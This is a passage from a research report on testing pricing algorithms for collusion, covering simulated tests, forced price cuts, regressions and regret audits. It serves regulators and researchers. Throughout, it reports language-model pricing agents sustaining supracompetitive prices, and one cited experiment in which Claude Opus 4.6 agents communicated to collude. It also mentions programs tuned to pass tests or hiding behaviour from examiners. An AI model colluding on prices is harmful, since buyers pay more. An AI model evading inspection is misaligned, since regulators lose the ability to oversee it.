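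*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) describes a stricter version in which the regulator publishes a formal specification and each firm must supply a proof that its program meets the specification. This would move the work from the inspector to the firm, but it would also require a mathematically exact definition of non-collusive pricing, which economists and lawyers have not agreed on.

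### From submission to verdict

A dynamic test does not require understanding how the program works internally. Hartline and colleagues outline an official test in which the regulator would prepare a set of test cases, announce one protocol for everyone, and prohibit programs that fail. A firm would either bring its program to the agency's premises or upload it to a cloud service.

The firm would have to hand over the version it actually uses, including everything that affects its prices. For a Q-learning program, that means the learned table, the learning rate and the schedule for experiments. For a language-model pricing agent, it means the exact model, the instructions, any saved notes and any minimum or maximum price the firm has set. Small changes in the instructions can change the prices, so an agency that tested the model alone would learn little about the firm's pricing agent.

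The agency then connects the program to simulated buyers. Because the tester chooses the costs and demand, they know the competitive and monopoly prices. Harrington recommends testing under a representative sample of cost and demand conditions, although it is hard to say which conditions represent a given market.

Choosing rivals for the test is difficult because the result can depend heavily on them. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested the same programs against different opponents, with learning switched off. The price version of the collusion index averaged 0.67 against the partners the programs had trained with, 0.13 against partners from other training runs, and 0.16 against nine simple scripted rivals. An agency that tested one firm's program against a rival the agency supplied would therefore have seen nearly competitive prices, even though the program kept prices high against the partners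 it had trained with.

The agency could avoid this problem in two ways. It could collect the programs of all the firms in a market and run them together, which requires the power to demand them all at once. Or it could leave learning switched on until the program has adapted to the new rival, which took tens of thousands of rounds in the original Q-learning experiment.

The tester runs the programs until prices settle, and repeats the simulation many times because chance affects the final prices. The tester can then measure how high those prices are and how each program responds when its rival changes its price.

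The first measurement requires a choice between price and profit. In their latest experiment, Fish and colleagues ran pairs of agents built on GPT-5.2 and found an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 0.272 per firm. The collusion index is then 0.70 if calculated from price and 0.43 if calculated from profit, so with a pass mark of 0.5 these agents would fail on price but pass on profit. The gap probably arises because some agents charged more than the monopoly price, which raises the average price but lowers profit.

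There is no generally accepted pass mark. A test could set a limit on the price level, which is easier to apply in a simulator because it avoids the difficulty of estimating the competitive price. A ban only on reward-punishment schemes would instead require evidence of how the algorithm responds to rivals' prices.

Hartline and colleagues connect the test's design to the two traditional forms of antitrust analysis. If every firm faces the same cases and the same pass mark, failing the test is itself the offence, as under a per se rule. If the agency simulates the firm's own market and studies how the program behaves there, the test falls under the rule of reason. The uniform test gives firms fair warning, and Harrington points out that a firm could have its software run the test on itself regularly. But developers could also tune a program to pass a published test, and a program tuned to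 the agency's standard market may behave differently in the market where it is used. A tailored test reduces that risk, but it leads experts to dispute every assumption in the simulation.

### The forced price cut

The best-known test of a program's responses is the forced price cut from the Q-learning experiment, which Calvano and colleagues recommend in *Science* to antitrust authorities. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) sets out precise steps for programs that can set any price, not only prices from a fixed list. The researcher turns off learning and random experiments, so each program follows a fixed rule. After the programs play for 50 rounds, the researcher makes one firm charge the price that would earn it the most in a single round, given its rival's last price. Both programs then set their own prices again.

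The following example shows how to judge the outcome. The prices are invented but resemble those in the Q-learning experiments, and the profits follow from the logit formula. Program A is forced to cut its price, and program B is its rival.

| Round | Price of A | Price of B | Profit of A | Change in A's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | |
| 1 (forced cut) | 1.61 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 |
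| 2 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.250 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.272 | −0.051 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.296 | −0.027 |
| 5 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 0.312 | −0.011 |
| 6 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.95, the losses in rounds 2 to 5 are worth 0.147 at the time of the cut. A gains 0.032 and loses 0.147, so the cut leaves it 0.115 worse off. All three signs of a reward-punishment scheme are present: B lowers its price after the cut, both prices climb back, and A would have done better to leave its price alone.

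The result for the third sign depends on the discount factor. In this example, the cut would be profitable if the factor were below about 0.34. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* raises the related difficulty that discounted losses are not an entirely fair measure for programs designed to maximise their average profit per round rather than their discounted profit.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on all 1,024 of their pairs. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, by 0.30 on average, and in 98% of pairs both prices later returned to their earlier pattern. On average the firm that cut its price gained 0.035 at first and lost 0.208 afterwards, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. The original result is therefore easy to reproduce, though it is less clear what it proves.

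### Price rises and other controls

A tester can also look for the two other signs that Calvano and colleagues list, price matching and a stronger response to price cuts than to price increases. To test for matching, the tester can move the rival's price up and down while holding costs and demand fixed. A program that matches prices will follow the whole change, whereas in the logit market a firm that cares only about the current round follows about 40% of it.

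To check whether a program responds more strongly to price cuts than to rises, the tester can force a rise as well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made one firm raise its price to the monopoly level for one round. The rival's price fell from about 1.78 to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, then returned, although a colluding rival should have welcomed the rise. Epivent and Lambin had earlier found the same price wars after rises. Human cartels respond more strongly to cuts, but these programs do not, so a tester relying on that asymmetry would have cleared them of collusion. Their response to a rise is not competitive either, since both a price matcher and a firm maximising its current profit would have charged more.

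The return to high prices is weak evidence on its own. With learning off, the two tables determine every future price from the last pair of prices, so a researcher can trace what happens from each of the 225 possible starting pairs. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting pair led to the same final price or the same repeating cycle, so prices would have returned after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers. Prices returned exactly to their earlier level in 70% of those trials, compared with 99% for trained programs.

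Checking whether prices return after a forced cut would do little to distinguish collusive programs from competitive ones. If random tables stood in for competitive programs, Harrington's likelihood ratio for this criterion would be 99 to 70, or about 1.4. This figure is only an illustration, because random tables are a poor model of competent competitors. The speed of the return is a better way to separate trained programs, which take about 5 rounds, from random tables, which take about 14.

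The most serious objection concerns the cut itself. A single cut followed by a return to the old rule is only one of many ways to deviate, and a firm might profit from a better plan. Once the rival's table is fixed, a researcher can calculate the best plan exactly. Let *s* be the last pair of prices, *r*(*s*) the rival's reply to it, and *V*(*s*) the greatest discounted profit that the firm can earn from then on. Then

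$$V(s)=\max_{p}\,\big[\,\pi(p,\,r(s))+\delta\,V(p,\,r(s))\,\big]$$

where the pair (*p*, *r*(*s*)) becomes the next situation. Solving this for all 225 situations gives the most profitable price in each. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan earned 17.5% more on average than the program's own rule. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response to their partner. On this evidence, the partner's reactions discourage the one-round cut but leave better deviations profitable, and high prices survive because neither program ever tries them.

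This result is in some tension with the original experiment, where each program's observed prices were a best response to the other's rule at the end of about half of the sessions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the difference mainly to the deviations that each study considered. But their programs also trained for a fixed time. When the two researchers trained five more pairs of programs until prices were stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%. Five pairs are too few to tell how much of the disagreement comes from training.

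Responses to rivals may still have mattered. In the original experiment, programs without memory earned little more than the competitive profit, and the new study did not repeat that comparison. The results suggest that Q-learning programs react to disturbances in a way that makes a simple price cut unprofitable, but do not enforce a high price as a well-designed cartel would. The drafters of a prohibition would have to decide whether such a rule "punishes" rivals. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend forced price rises, unfamiliar partners, random tables and the best-plan calculation as standard checks before a firm deploys a pricing program. With only a single forced price cut, a court would have a chart that looks like retaliation but could not rule out other explanations.

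### Finding out what to prohibit

All these tests require knowing which properties to look for. Harrington proposes a three-step research programme to find them, and Calvano and colleagues adopt a similar one in their *Science* article.

Researchers would first simulate markets in which some learning programs end up colluding and others competing, using many kinds of programs and market conditions. Harrington acknowledges that Ezrachi and Stucke had already suggested such a laboratory, which they called a "collusion incubator", in their 2016 book *Virtual Competition*.

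The second step is to examine the programs and find properties that are common among those that set high prices and rare among those that set competitive prices. These properties would have a high likelihood ratio and be candidates for prohibition. The *Science* article warns that programs may invent methods no economist has thought of, as they have in chess. It suggests giving a learning program a second component that translates the program's strategy into a verbal explanation.

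In the third step, researchers prevent the programs from using the suspect property and run the markets again. A good ban would make high prices less frequent without distorting prices that were already competitive. Researchers need to test this because a property can accompany high prices without causing them, and banning such a property would burden firms without lowering prices.

Harrington compares the task with preventing discrimination by software that assesses loans or insurance. Removing race from the data is often not enough, because the software may infer it from a person's address, income and education. Pricing programs could get around a restriction similarly. If the law barred a program from reading its rival's price, the program could still detect a price cut from its own sales. In the logit market, a program charging 1.78 sells 0.414 when its rival also charges 1.78, but only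 0.295 when the rival charges 1.61.

There is also some evidence that an obvious restriction, keeping programs from using their rivals' past prices, can make high prices more durable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which Q-learning programs trained in separate runs returned to competitive prices on average when they were paired. When the researchers let each program remember only its own last price, collusion survived the change of partner.

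Researchers routinely produce high prices in the laboratory, which is the first of the three steps. The second step remains unsettled, as the dispute over the forced price cut shows, and few researchers have attempted the third. Garra tried a mild restriction on language-model agents by adding a warning to their instructions that a regulator was monitoring the market. In seven runs with the warning and seven without, the price form of the collusion index fell from 0.57 without it to 0.24 with it, but prices stayed above the competitive level in most of the runs with the warning.

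### Testing a language-model agent

Fish and colleagues ran such a test with language models as the pricing agents. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received its goal, its cost per unit, an upper limit on sensible prices, and a record of the last 100 rounds with both firms' prices and its own sales and profits. It did not receive the demand formula or any indication that its competitor was also software.

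A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the researchers told each agent to write down its plans and insights after each round and included these notes in its next instructions. They compared two prompts that both set long-run profit as the goal. The first also included a warning against undermining profitability, and the second a reminder that charging less than the competitor usually brings more sales. They ran each prompt 21 times, split across three currency scales in case the model treated a price of 1.50 differently from a price of 15.

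Before the main experiment, Fish and colleagues checked that the model could find a profitable price as a monopolist. An official test would need a similar check, because an agent that cannot price sensibly even without competitors might pass only because it prices badly. DeepSeek-V3, one of the models Garra considered, failed such a check. Cost should not be an obstacle to this kind of testing, since Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100 on the cheaper model DeepSeek-V3.1.

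A language-model agent has no table to read, and Fish and colleagues did not force price cuts. They looked for rewards and punishments in the prices the agents had already set, using the regression

$$p_{i,t}=k_i+g\,p_{i,t-1}+h\,p_{j,t-1}+e_{i,t}$$

$p_{i,t}$ is the agent's price in round *t*, and the two prices on the right are the agent's and its rival's prices in the previous round. The constant $k_i$ gives each firm in each run its own average level, and $e_{i,t}$ is the part the equation doesn't explain. The coefficient *g* measures how closely an agent sticks to its own last price, and *h* how closely it follows its rival's. The researchers used only rounds 101 to 300, in which every agent had a full 100-round record, with 2,100 observations for each prompt. Garra repeated the analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1 and added a version for the early rounds. Standard errors for *h* are in brackets.

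| Model and prompt | Rounds | Own last price (*g*) | Rival's last price (*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first prompt | 101–300 | 0.484 | 0.103 (0.046) |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 101–300 | 0.280 | 0.022 (0.013) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first prompt | 101–300 | 0.919 | 0.077 (0.034) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second prompt | 101–300 | 0.829 | 0.165 (0.040) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first prompt | 2–150 | 0.610 | 0.329 (0.091) |
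| DeepSeek-V3.1, second prompt | 2–150 | 0.269 | 0.526 (0.089) |

With GPT-4 and the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of about 0.01 in the agent's next price. Because *g* was high, part of this reduction lasted into later rounds. Fish and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme, and note that it was steeper under the first prompt, the prompt that led to higher prices.

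Garra's results undermine that last connection. With DeepSeek-V3.1, agents under the second prompt followed their rivals more closely, yet their average price was below the competitive level. A tester who ranked agents by *h* would have judged the more competitive group more likely to be colluding. Garra's estimates of these responses were also much larger in the early rounds, when agents were still searching for a price, than later, when prices hardly moved.

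Ordinary competition also produces a positive coefficient, about 0.4 for a firm that cares only about the current round. All four estimates for rounds 101 to 300 are well below 0.4, so their size is not evidence of punishment.

A forced price cut is stronger evidence than a regression on ordinary price data. The tester decides when the cut happens, so nothing else in the market can have caused both the cut and the response. In ordinary data, two agents' prices may move together because both agents are still learning about the same buyers. A regression also cannot estimate how agents respond to price changes if prices stay high and never change. And because the equation gives price rises and cuts the same coefficient, it cannot show whether agents respond more strongly to cuts.

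A tester can also force price cuts on language-model agents. Fish and colleagues reset finished runs to an earlier round and replaced an agent's written plan to see how its price changed. The tester could use the same technique to replace the rival's last price, run the agent from that point many times to average out its randomness, and compare the results with runs from the unaltered record. Unlike with Q-learning, the tester can't switch learning off, because the agent learns by reading its record and its notes. A forced cut would stay in that record for 100 rounds, so each trial would have to start from a fresh copy of the run.

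### The precedent of trading algorithms

The EU already requires investment firms to test the algorithms they trade with. The requirement comes from MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, which has applied since January 2018. A supplementary regulation, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, sets out the details. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates a trading algorithm, it must test the algorithm in an environment separate from its live trading systems. The tests must check, among other things, that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it still works when markets are under stress. Trading venues must provide test environments, and firms must review their systems every year.

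These rules show that regulators can make testing a condition of using an algorithm in a fast-moving market. They are less helpful in deciding what a collusion test should contain. Firms normally run the tests themselves and remain responsible for them, so there is no official examiner and no uniform pass mark for conduct towards competitors. The tests are also designed to find malfunctions, so they would not detect a pricing program that has learned to keep prices high, because it causes no disorder and earns the large profit its owner asked for.

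### Inputs that no test covers

Some limits would remain even with a perfect simulator. In *Controlling Algorithmic Collusion* (2019), Gata, then an adviser at the Portuguese competition authority, argues that results from the theory of computation seriously restrict any attempt to vet pricing algorithms in advance. The best known is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. To see how this applies to pricing, suppose a program runs an unrelated calculation in the background and starts punishing price cuts only when the calculation finishes. A procedure that could always tell whether a program will ever punish price cuts could also tell whether any calculation finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

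This rules out a method that works for every possible program, but some programs can still be checked. The researchers who traced Q-learning tables from all 225 starting points did this. A regulator could also refuse any program it could not verify, though it would then reject many harmless ones.

The number of possible inputs is a more practical obstacle. Each of Fish and colleagues' agents received a record containing 200 prices. If each price could take just 100 values, there would be 10<sup>400</sup> possible records, before counting sales, profits and notes. Harrington replies that a tester interested in one property, such as how the algorithm responds to rivals' prices, may only need to vary those prices under a representative sample of other conditions.

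Sampling provides a narrow guarantee. If a tester draws 1,000 records at random and finds no retaliation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of records drawn in the same way would trigger retaliation, since 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. The guarantee does not cover records drawn in a different way, and a real market may keep producing records that the tester's method almost never would. Hartline and colleagues make this objection in their 2024 paper and also mention software that hides its behaviour from examiners. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in 1970 that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs but never to show their absence". A failed test can be good evidence against a program, but a pass is weak evidence in its favour unless the program is small enough to check completely.

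A program that keeps learning after a test may no longer follow the rule that the tester examined. Harrington points out that this also hampers investigations, because investigators may suspect collusion from last year's prices but have only this year's program to test. He thinks the difficulty may be manageable if a program's treatment of rivals changes slowly, even while it adjusts other things. Firms could also keep dated copies of their programs. The EU's trading rules require a new test after a substantial update, but a Q-learning program updates its table after every round, so a regulator would have to decide how much change should trigger another test.

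## What a simulated test must vary to predict real markets

Collusion takes at least two sellers, so a simulated test describes how a group of programs behaves in one market. The same program may charge nearly the monopoly price against one rival and close to the competitive price against another. To predict what will happen after a firm installs its software, a tester therefore has to run it under several conditions.

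### Instructions, settings and tools

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that look equally harmless. With GPT-4, the profit prompt, which warns against undermining profitability, brought total profits close to the monopoly level, and some agents charged more than the monopoly price. The undercutting prompt, which mentions the extra sales from charging less than the competitor, led to an average price of 1.69, still 15% above the competitive price. The reminder about sales gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt also answered, when asked, that a lower price sells more.

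Garra ran each prompt 21 times with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profit prompt and 29% of runs with the undercutting prompt. The average price across the undercutting runs was below the competitive level. An agency that judged by average price would therefore have failed the undercutting prompt on GPT-4 and passed it on DeepSeek-V3.1. A single run could also have misled the agency, because about a quarter of the runs with the profit prompt did not end above the competitive price.

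The effect of an instruction is hard to predict. In theory, a seller that cares less about the future has less reason to keep prices high. Fish and colleagues added a sentence to the undercutting prompt saying that early profit is better than later profit, and the average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, gave their agents the discount factor as a number. Two agents built on a small open version of DeepSeek-R1 charged 1.80 on average with a factor of 0.95, and 1.47, the competitive price, with a factor of 0. The two experiments used different models, and a factor of 0 is a much stronger instruction than a mild preference for early profit.

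Keppo and colleagues also told agents built on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. Few firms would keep the instruction, because at that price each earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. The researchers add that an authority might not be able to verify that a firm was using the instruction.

Settings other than the prompt also affect prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write a fixed pricing rule, which then competed with another rule for 50 rounds. The competitive price in their market is 2 and the monopoly price is 10. They included Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5, both released in February 2026, and tested each model with its reasoning mode on and off. GLM-5 with reasoning on reached higher prices than any other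 model or any group of human participants. Most of the models chose a high starting price and then matched the rival's price.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test in which a model released in 2026 sets a new price every round and cannot communicate with its rival. The newest model that Fish and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, from December 2025. They also cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 models could communicate and did so to collude. An agent that passes a test without email or chat may behave differently once a firm gives it access to them. The agent therefore needs a new test whenever its model, prompt, memory or tools change.

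### Rivals

Most experiments pair a program with a copy of itself. Keppo and colleagues kept one patient agent (discount factor 0.95) and varied its rival, running each pairing ten times. The table adds two impatient agents for comparison, and its last column gives the price version of the collusion index.

| Pairing | Average price | Standard deviation between runs | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient copies | 1.801 | 0.027 | 0.73 |
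| Patient agent and a patient agent on a smaller model | 1.775 | 0.013 | 0.67 |
| Patient agent and an impatient one | 1.619 | 0.023 | 0.32 |
| Patient agent and a patient one that cannot see its rival's prices | 1.576 | 0.007 | 0.23 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 1.583 | 0.036 | 0.24 |
| Patient agent and a Q-learning program with learning off | 1.506 | 0.022 | 0.07 |
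| Two impatient copies | 1.472 | 0.012 | 0.00 |

A tester would have scored the same agent at 0.73 or 0.07, depending on the rival. The true gap is a little smaller, because prices never settled against Q-learning, and for those pairings the researchers report only the lower of the two final-round prices.

Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learning to a difference in technology. In their account, the language model holds prices steady to signal cooperation, and the Q-learning program cannot interpret the signal. The change of rival could also explain much of the result, because the Q-learning program had learned its prices against another Q-learning program. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained Q-learning programs with new rivals, the index also fell sharply, then recovered as the programs kept learning.

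A pair of models of different sizes, one less capable than the other, charged almost as much as two copies of the same model, but took 458 rounds on average to settle, compared with 195 for the copies. A test of 300 rounds, the length that Fish and colleagues used, would have ended too early.

The pairing in which one agent could not see its rival's prices follows from the theory of punishment. If a seller notices a price cut only with probability ρ, high prices last when

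$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D-\pi^M}{(\pi^D-\pi^M)+\rho\,(\pi^M-\pi^N)}$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from undercutting for one round, $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price and $\pi^N$ the competitive profit. With the profits from the logit example, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. At a discount factor of 0.95, a chance of about 3.4% would be enough. In theory, then, a seller with very poor data can still deter price cuts. In the experiment, the agent without data held its price near 1.60 and did not respond when its rival tried charging more, and the rival settled at 1.55.

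Pairing different agents did not always bring prices down to a safe level. With GPT-5-mini, the average price was 2.00 when a patient agent faced an impatient one and 2.09 when the agents had unequal data, both above the monopoly price of 1.92. Fish and colleagues matched an agent with the profit prompt against one with the undercutting prompt, and both still charged supracompetitive prices. The agent with the profit prompt charged less than it did against a copy of itself and earned less than its rival.

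The prices produced by human-written pricing rules also depend on the partner's rule. Hillenbrand and colleagues had 966 participants build rules on a dashboard like those that online sellers use. Pairs that designed their rules without help reached an average market price of 3.43. The average was 1.85 higher when the dashboard recommended a price-matching rule with a starting price of 10 and let sellers adopt it with one click. This increase shrank to 0.63 when the researchers replayed the rules from the first game against rules that other participants had built without help. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because only one seller in each replayed pair had seen the recommendation. Among rules written by language models, the average price was 5.20 when both models had reasoning turned on and 3.55 across all combinations of models and settings.

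In these experiments, every pair of language-model agents starts fresh. None of the researchers matched an agent whose prices had settled with a new rival while letting it keep its notes and price record, so it is unknown whether an agent that colluded with one rival would also collude with the next.

### The number of sellers

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows, and the Q-learning programs of Calvano and colleagues followed that pattern. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports the same pattern in three commercial language models, whose profit-based index fell by at least half when a third seller joined. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the index fell from 0.98 to 0.36.

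Keppo and colleagues report that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they compare all of these prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises, and the demand formula that gives 1.47 for two sellers also gives the correct benchmarks for three, four and five.

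| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Increase over competitive price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% | 0.26 |

By this measure, three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price, and four sellers exceeded the competitive price by the same percentage as two. Five sellers' prices never settled but stayed well above the competitive price. The index falls with more than three sellers, but much less than the published percentages imply. An agency that used the two-seller benchmark for every market would make the same mistake and clear programs that it should investigate.

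### Demand and the timing of price changes

Fish and colleagues tested whether random changes in demand would disturb the agents' pricing. In each round they set the appeal of buying nothing at random to −0.05, 0 or 0.05, and they told the agents that market conditions change. Prices stayed supracompetitive under both prompts and were still higher under the profit prompt. But these shocks were very small. By the demand formula, they change total sales by about 1% at the competitive price and by less than 4% at a price of 1.80. In a market where sales swing by a third, a rival's price cut would be much harder to distinguish from a fall in demand. The agents also charged supracompetitive prices when one firm's product was better than the other's.

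Most simulators make all programs choose their prices at the same moment, which real sellers seldom do. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, gave two Q-learning programs separate random schedules for updating their prices. They varied the chance that both would update together, from never to always, and tested three levels of information about the rival.

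Programs with no information about past prices colluded only when they often updated together. The researchers explain this using a market with one high and one low price. While both programs charge the low price, their estimates of its profit fall. If they update together, they tend to switch to the high price at the same time, and it is profitable for both. If only one switches, the other still undercuts it, so the high price earns little and the program doesn't keep it.

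For programs that saw the rival's average price since their own last update, the index also stayed high only when joint updates were frequent. When they were rare, the index was barely above that of programs choosing at random. For programs that saw the rival's current price, the index stayed very high however rarely they updated together. A simulator with simultaneous updates would therefore overstate the danger from a program that receives only averages, but not from one that reads competitors' current prices off their websites. The study used only ten runs per setting for the programs that saw a rival's prices. It also tested only Q-learning, so it does not show how language models would respond.

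Petrol markets provide some support for this. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic studies find higher prices and tacit collusion there. Germany also publishes every station's prices but lets stations choose when to change them, and its policy increased competition. The two markets differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

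### Managers who can refuse the algorithm

A simulation assumes that firms use the algorithm, but in practice a manager decides whether to install it and may overrule it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) studied that decision with 300 people, who played five pricing games of many rounds each. Prices were whole numbers from 0 to 5, buyers went to the cheaper seller and paid at most 4, and any price up to 2 could be competitive.

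A third of the participants set prices themselves. Another third could hand over all pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, and the rest could ask for its recommendations and override them. The algorithm was a Q-learning program that the researchers had trained against other programs and then stopped from learning. It charged 4 if both sellers had charged 4 or both had charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise it charged 1. Two copies of the program charge the monopoly price of 4 in every round, so it would fail any collusion test that pairs it with itself.

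Between 45% and 86% of participants used the algorithm, depending on the game and on whether they could override it. In the first game, full delegation raised the average market price to 3.16, compared with 2.52 where no algorithm was available. By the last game, the average price was higher without an algorithm (3.12) than with full delegation (2.72) or recommendations (2.22).

After the first game, only about a quarter of the pairs in the full-delegation group consisted of two algorithms. Around half paired an algorithm with a person, and many of these people undercut the algorithm. The algorithm then dropped its price to 1 and returned to 4 only after a round in which both sellers had charged 1. If the person went straight back to 4, the algorithm stayed at 1. Participants did not learn well enough how to restore the high price.

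Testing an algorithm against a copy of itself would have predicted the price correctly for pairs of algorithms but poorly for all other groups. This result fits the German petrol data, where margins in small markets rose only if every station had adopted the software. It may not apply to a program that keeps learning, because it could find a punishment that people understand more easily.

### A test battery and its size

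A battery that covered all these factors might use the firm's prompt and two rewordings, four kinds of rival, markets with two, three and four sellers, steady and changing demand, and simultaneous and separate updates. The rivals could be a copy, the same model with different instructions, a different program that keeps learning, and a set of pricing rules written by people. Saved rules are a cheap substitute for live participants: Hillenbrand and colleagues calculated prices for 169,840 match-ups from rules they had already collected. The number of combinations is

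$$3\times4\times3\times2\times2=144$$

and the tester has to repeat each one, because chance affects where prices settle.

Suppose the agency wants to distinguish a collusion index of 0.2 from 0. It accepts a 5% risk of failing a program whose true index is 0, and wants a 90% chance of catching one whose true index is 0.2. If σ is the standard deviation of the index between runs, the number of runs for one combination is roughly

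$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,\sigma^2}{0.2^2}+\frac{1.645^2}{2}\approx 214\,\sigma^2+1.4$$

The numbers 1.645 and 1.282 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 90%. The last term corrects for estimating σ from the same runs.

In Lee and Park's results with commercial models and three sellers, standard deviations range from 0.07 to 0.69, depending on the model and prompt. An agency that tests many combinations also needs a stricter significance threshold for each one. In 144 tests at the 5% significance level, a perfectly competitive program would fail about seven by chance. To avoid this, the totals in the table are based on a threshold of 5% divided by the number of combinations.

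| Standard deviation between runs | Runs for one combination | Total for 8 combinations | Total for 144 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 3 | 40 | 1,296 |
| 0.15 | 7 | 96 | 2,736 |
| 0.45 | 45 | 608 | 16,848 |
| 0.69 | 104 | 1,392 | 38,304 |

The hundred main runs by Keppo and colleagues took 2,235 hours of computing, about 22 hours each. At that rate, 16,848 runs would take about 377,000 hours and 608 runs about 13,600, although an agency could run many at once.

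The smaller battery of eight combinations keeps the four kinds of rival, because changing the rival moved the index more than almost anything else. It also keeps two market sizes, the actual number of sellers and one fewer, in case a competitor leaves. The other factors do not need separate combinations:

- If the test covers one firm's agent, the tester can use that firm's prompt alone. A supplier whose customers write their own prompts would still need the rewordings, which brings the total to 24 combinations.
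- The tester can copy the timing of updates from the firm's records. It has to be realistic, but it does not have to vary.
- Demand can change at random within every run, by as much as it does in the real market.
- Model size made little difference to prices, so a smaller version of the same model does not need its own place among the rivals.

The agency should measure how much results vary between runs before deciding how many runs to do. Lee and Park ran each model three times per prompt, and with three runs the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. Ten pilot runs narrow that range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Measuring prices only after they have settled may reduce the variation. Keppo and colleagues did this, and for two patient copies their standard deviation in price was 0.027, which equals only 0.06 on the price version of the index. Lee and Park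 instead averaged profits over all 300 rounds, including the early ones when agents were still searching for a price.

The pass mark should apply to prices as well as profits, since the two versions of the index can give different results. If both firms charge 2.31, as the patient GPT-5-mini agents did on average, they score 1.86 on price but 0.14 on profit, so they would pass a profit limit of 0.2.

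The agency should also judge each combination separately. A program that scores 0.7 against copies of itself and 0 against every other rival would average 0.175 across the eight combinations and pass. Failing against copies is serious where competitors buy from the same supplier, but much less so where each firm builds its own software.

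## Auditing the prices an algorithm set while in use

A simulated test can mislead if the tester chooses unrealistic rivals, demand or timing. In 2024, Hartline and colleagues proposed using data from real rivals and buyers instead, without examining the program's code. Each firm would log the prices its algorithm set and the sales that followed, and a regulator would run a statistical test on the log. No competition authority appears to have adopted the proposal.

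### Calibrated regret

The audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by replacing the prices it charged. Suppose a seller with cost *c* per unit charged $p_t$ in round *t*, and let $x_t(p)$ be the amount it would have sold at price *p*, given what its rivals charged in that round. A replacement rule σ assigns a new price to each price the seller used. The seller's calibrated regret over *T* rounds is

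$$R=\max_{\sigma}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[(\sigma(p_t)-c)\,x_t(\sigma(p_t))-(p_t-c)\,x_t(p_t)\Big]$$

If the seller charged 10 in some rounds and 12 in others, the rule can change every 10 to 9 and every 12 to 13, but it cannot treat two rounds differently if the seller charged the same price in both. An auditor can therefore work out the best rule one price at a time, first finding the single price that would have earned the most across all the rounds at 12, then doing the same for the rounds at 10.

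A seller with no calibrated regret is responding as well as it can to its market, because each price was the best one for the rounds in which the seller used it. This is true even if the seller has private information. For example, a hotel that expects a busy week will charge more that week, so those rounds form their own group, and the calculation checks whether the higher price was right for them.

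The calculation can detect collusion because it keeps rivals' prices as they were, ignoring any punishment that a price cut would have provoked. In the logit market described earlier, when both firms charge the monopoly price, each earns 0.337 per round but could have earned 0.412 by undercutting the other. Each firm's regret is therefore about 0.074, even if the threat of a price war made undercutting unprofitable in the long run. At the competitive price, regret is zero.

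Hartline and colleagues accept that firms can fail the audit even when they are in equilibrium in the repeated game. They regard such an equilibrium as collusive if the firms are not also playing a best response in each round. For the same reason, they distrust algorithms that minimise "policy regret", which accounts for rivals' reactions.

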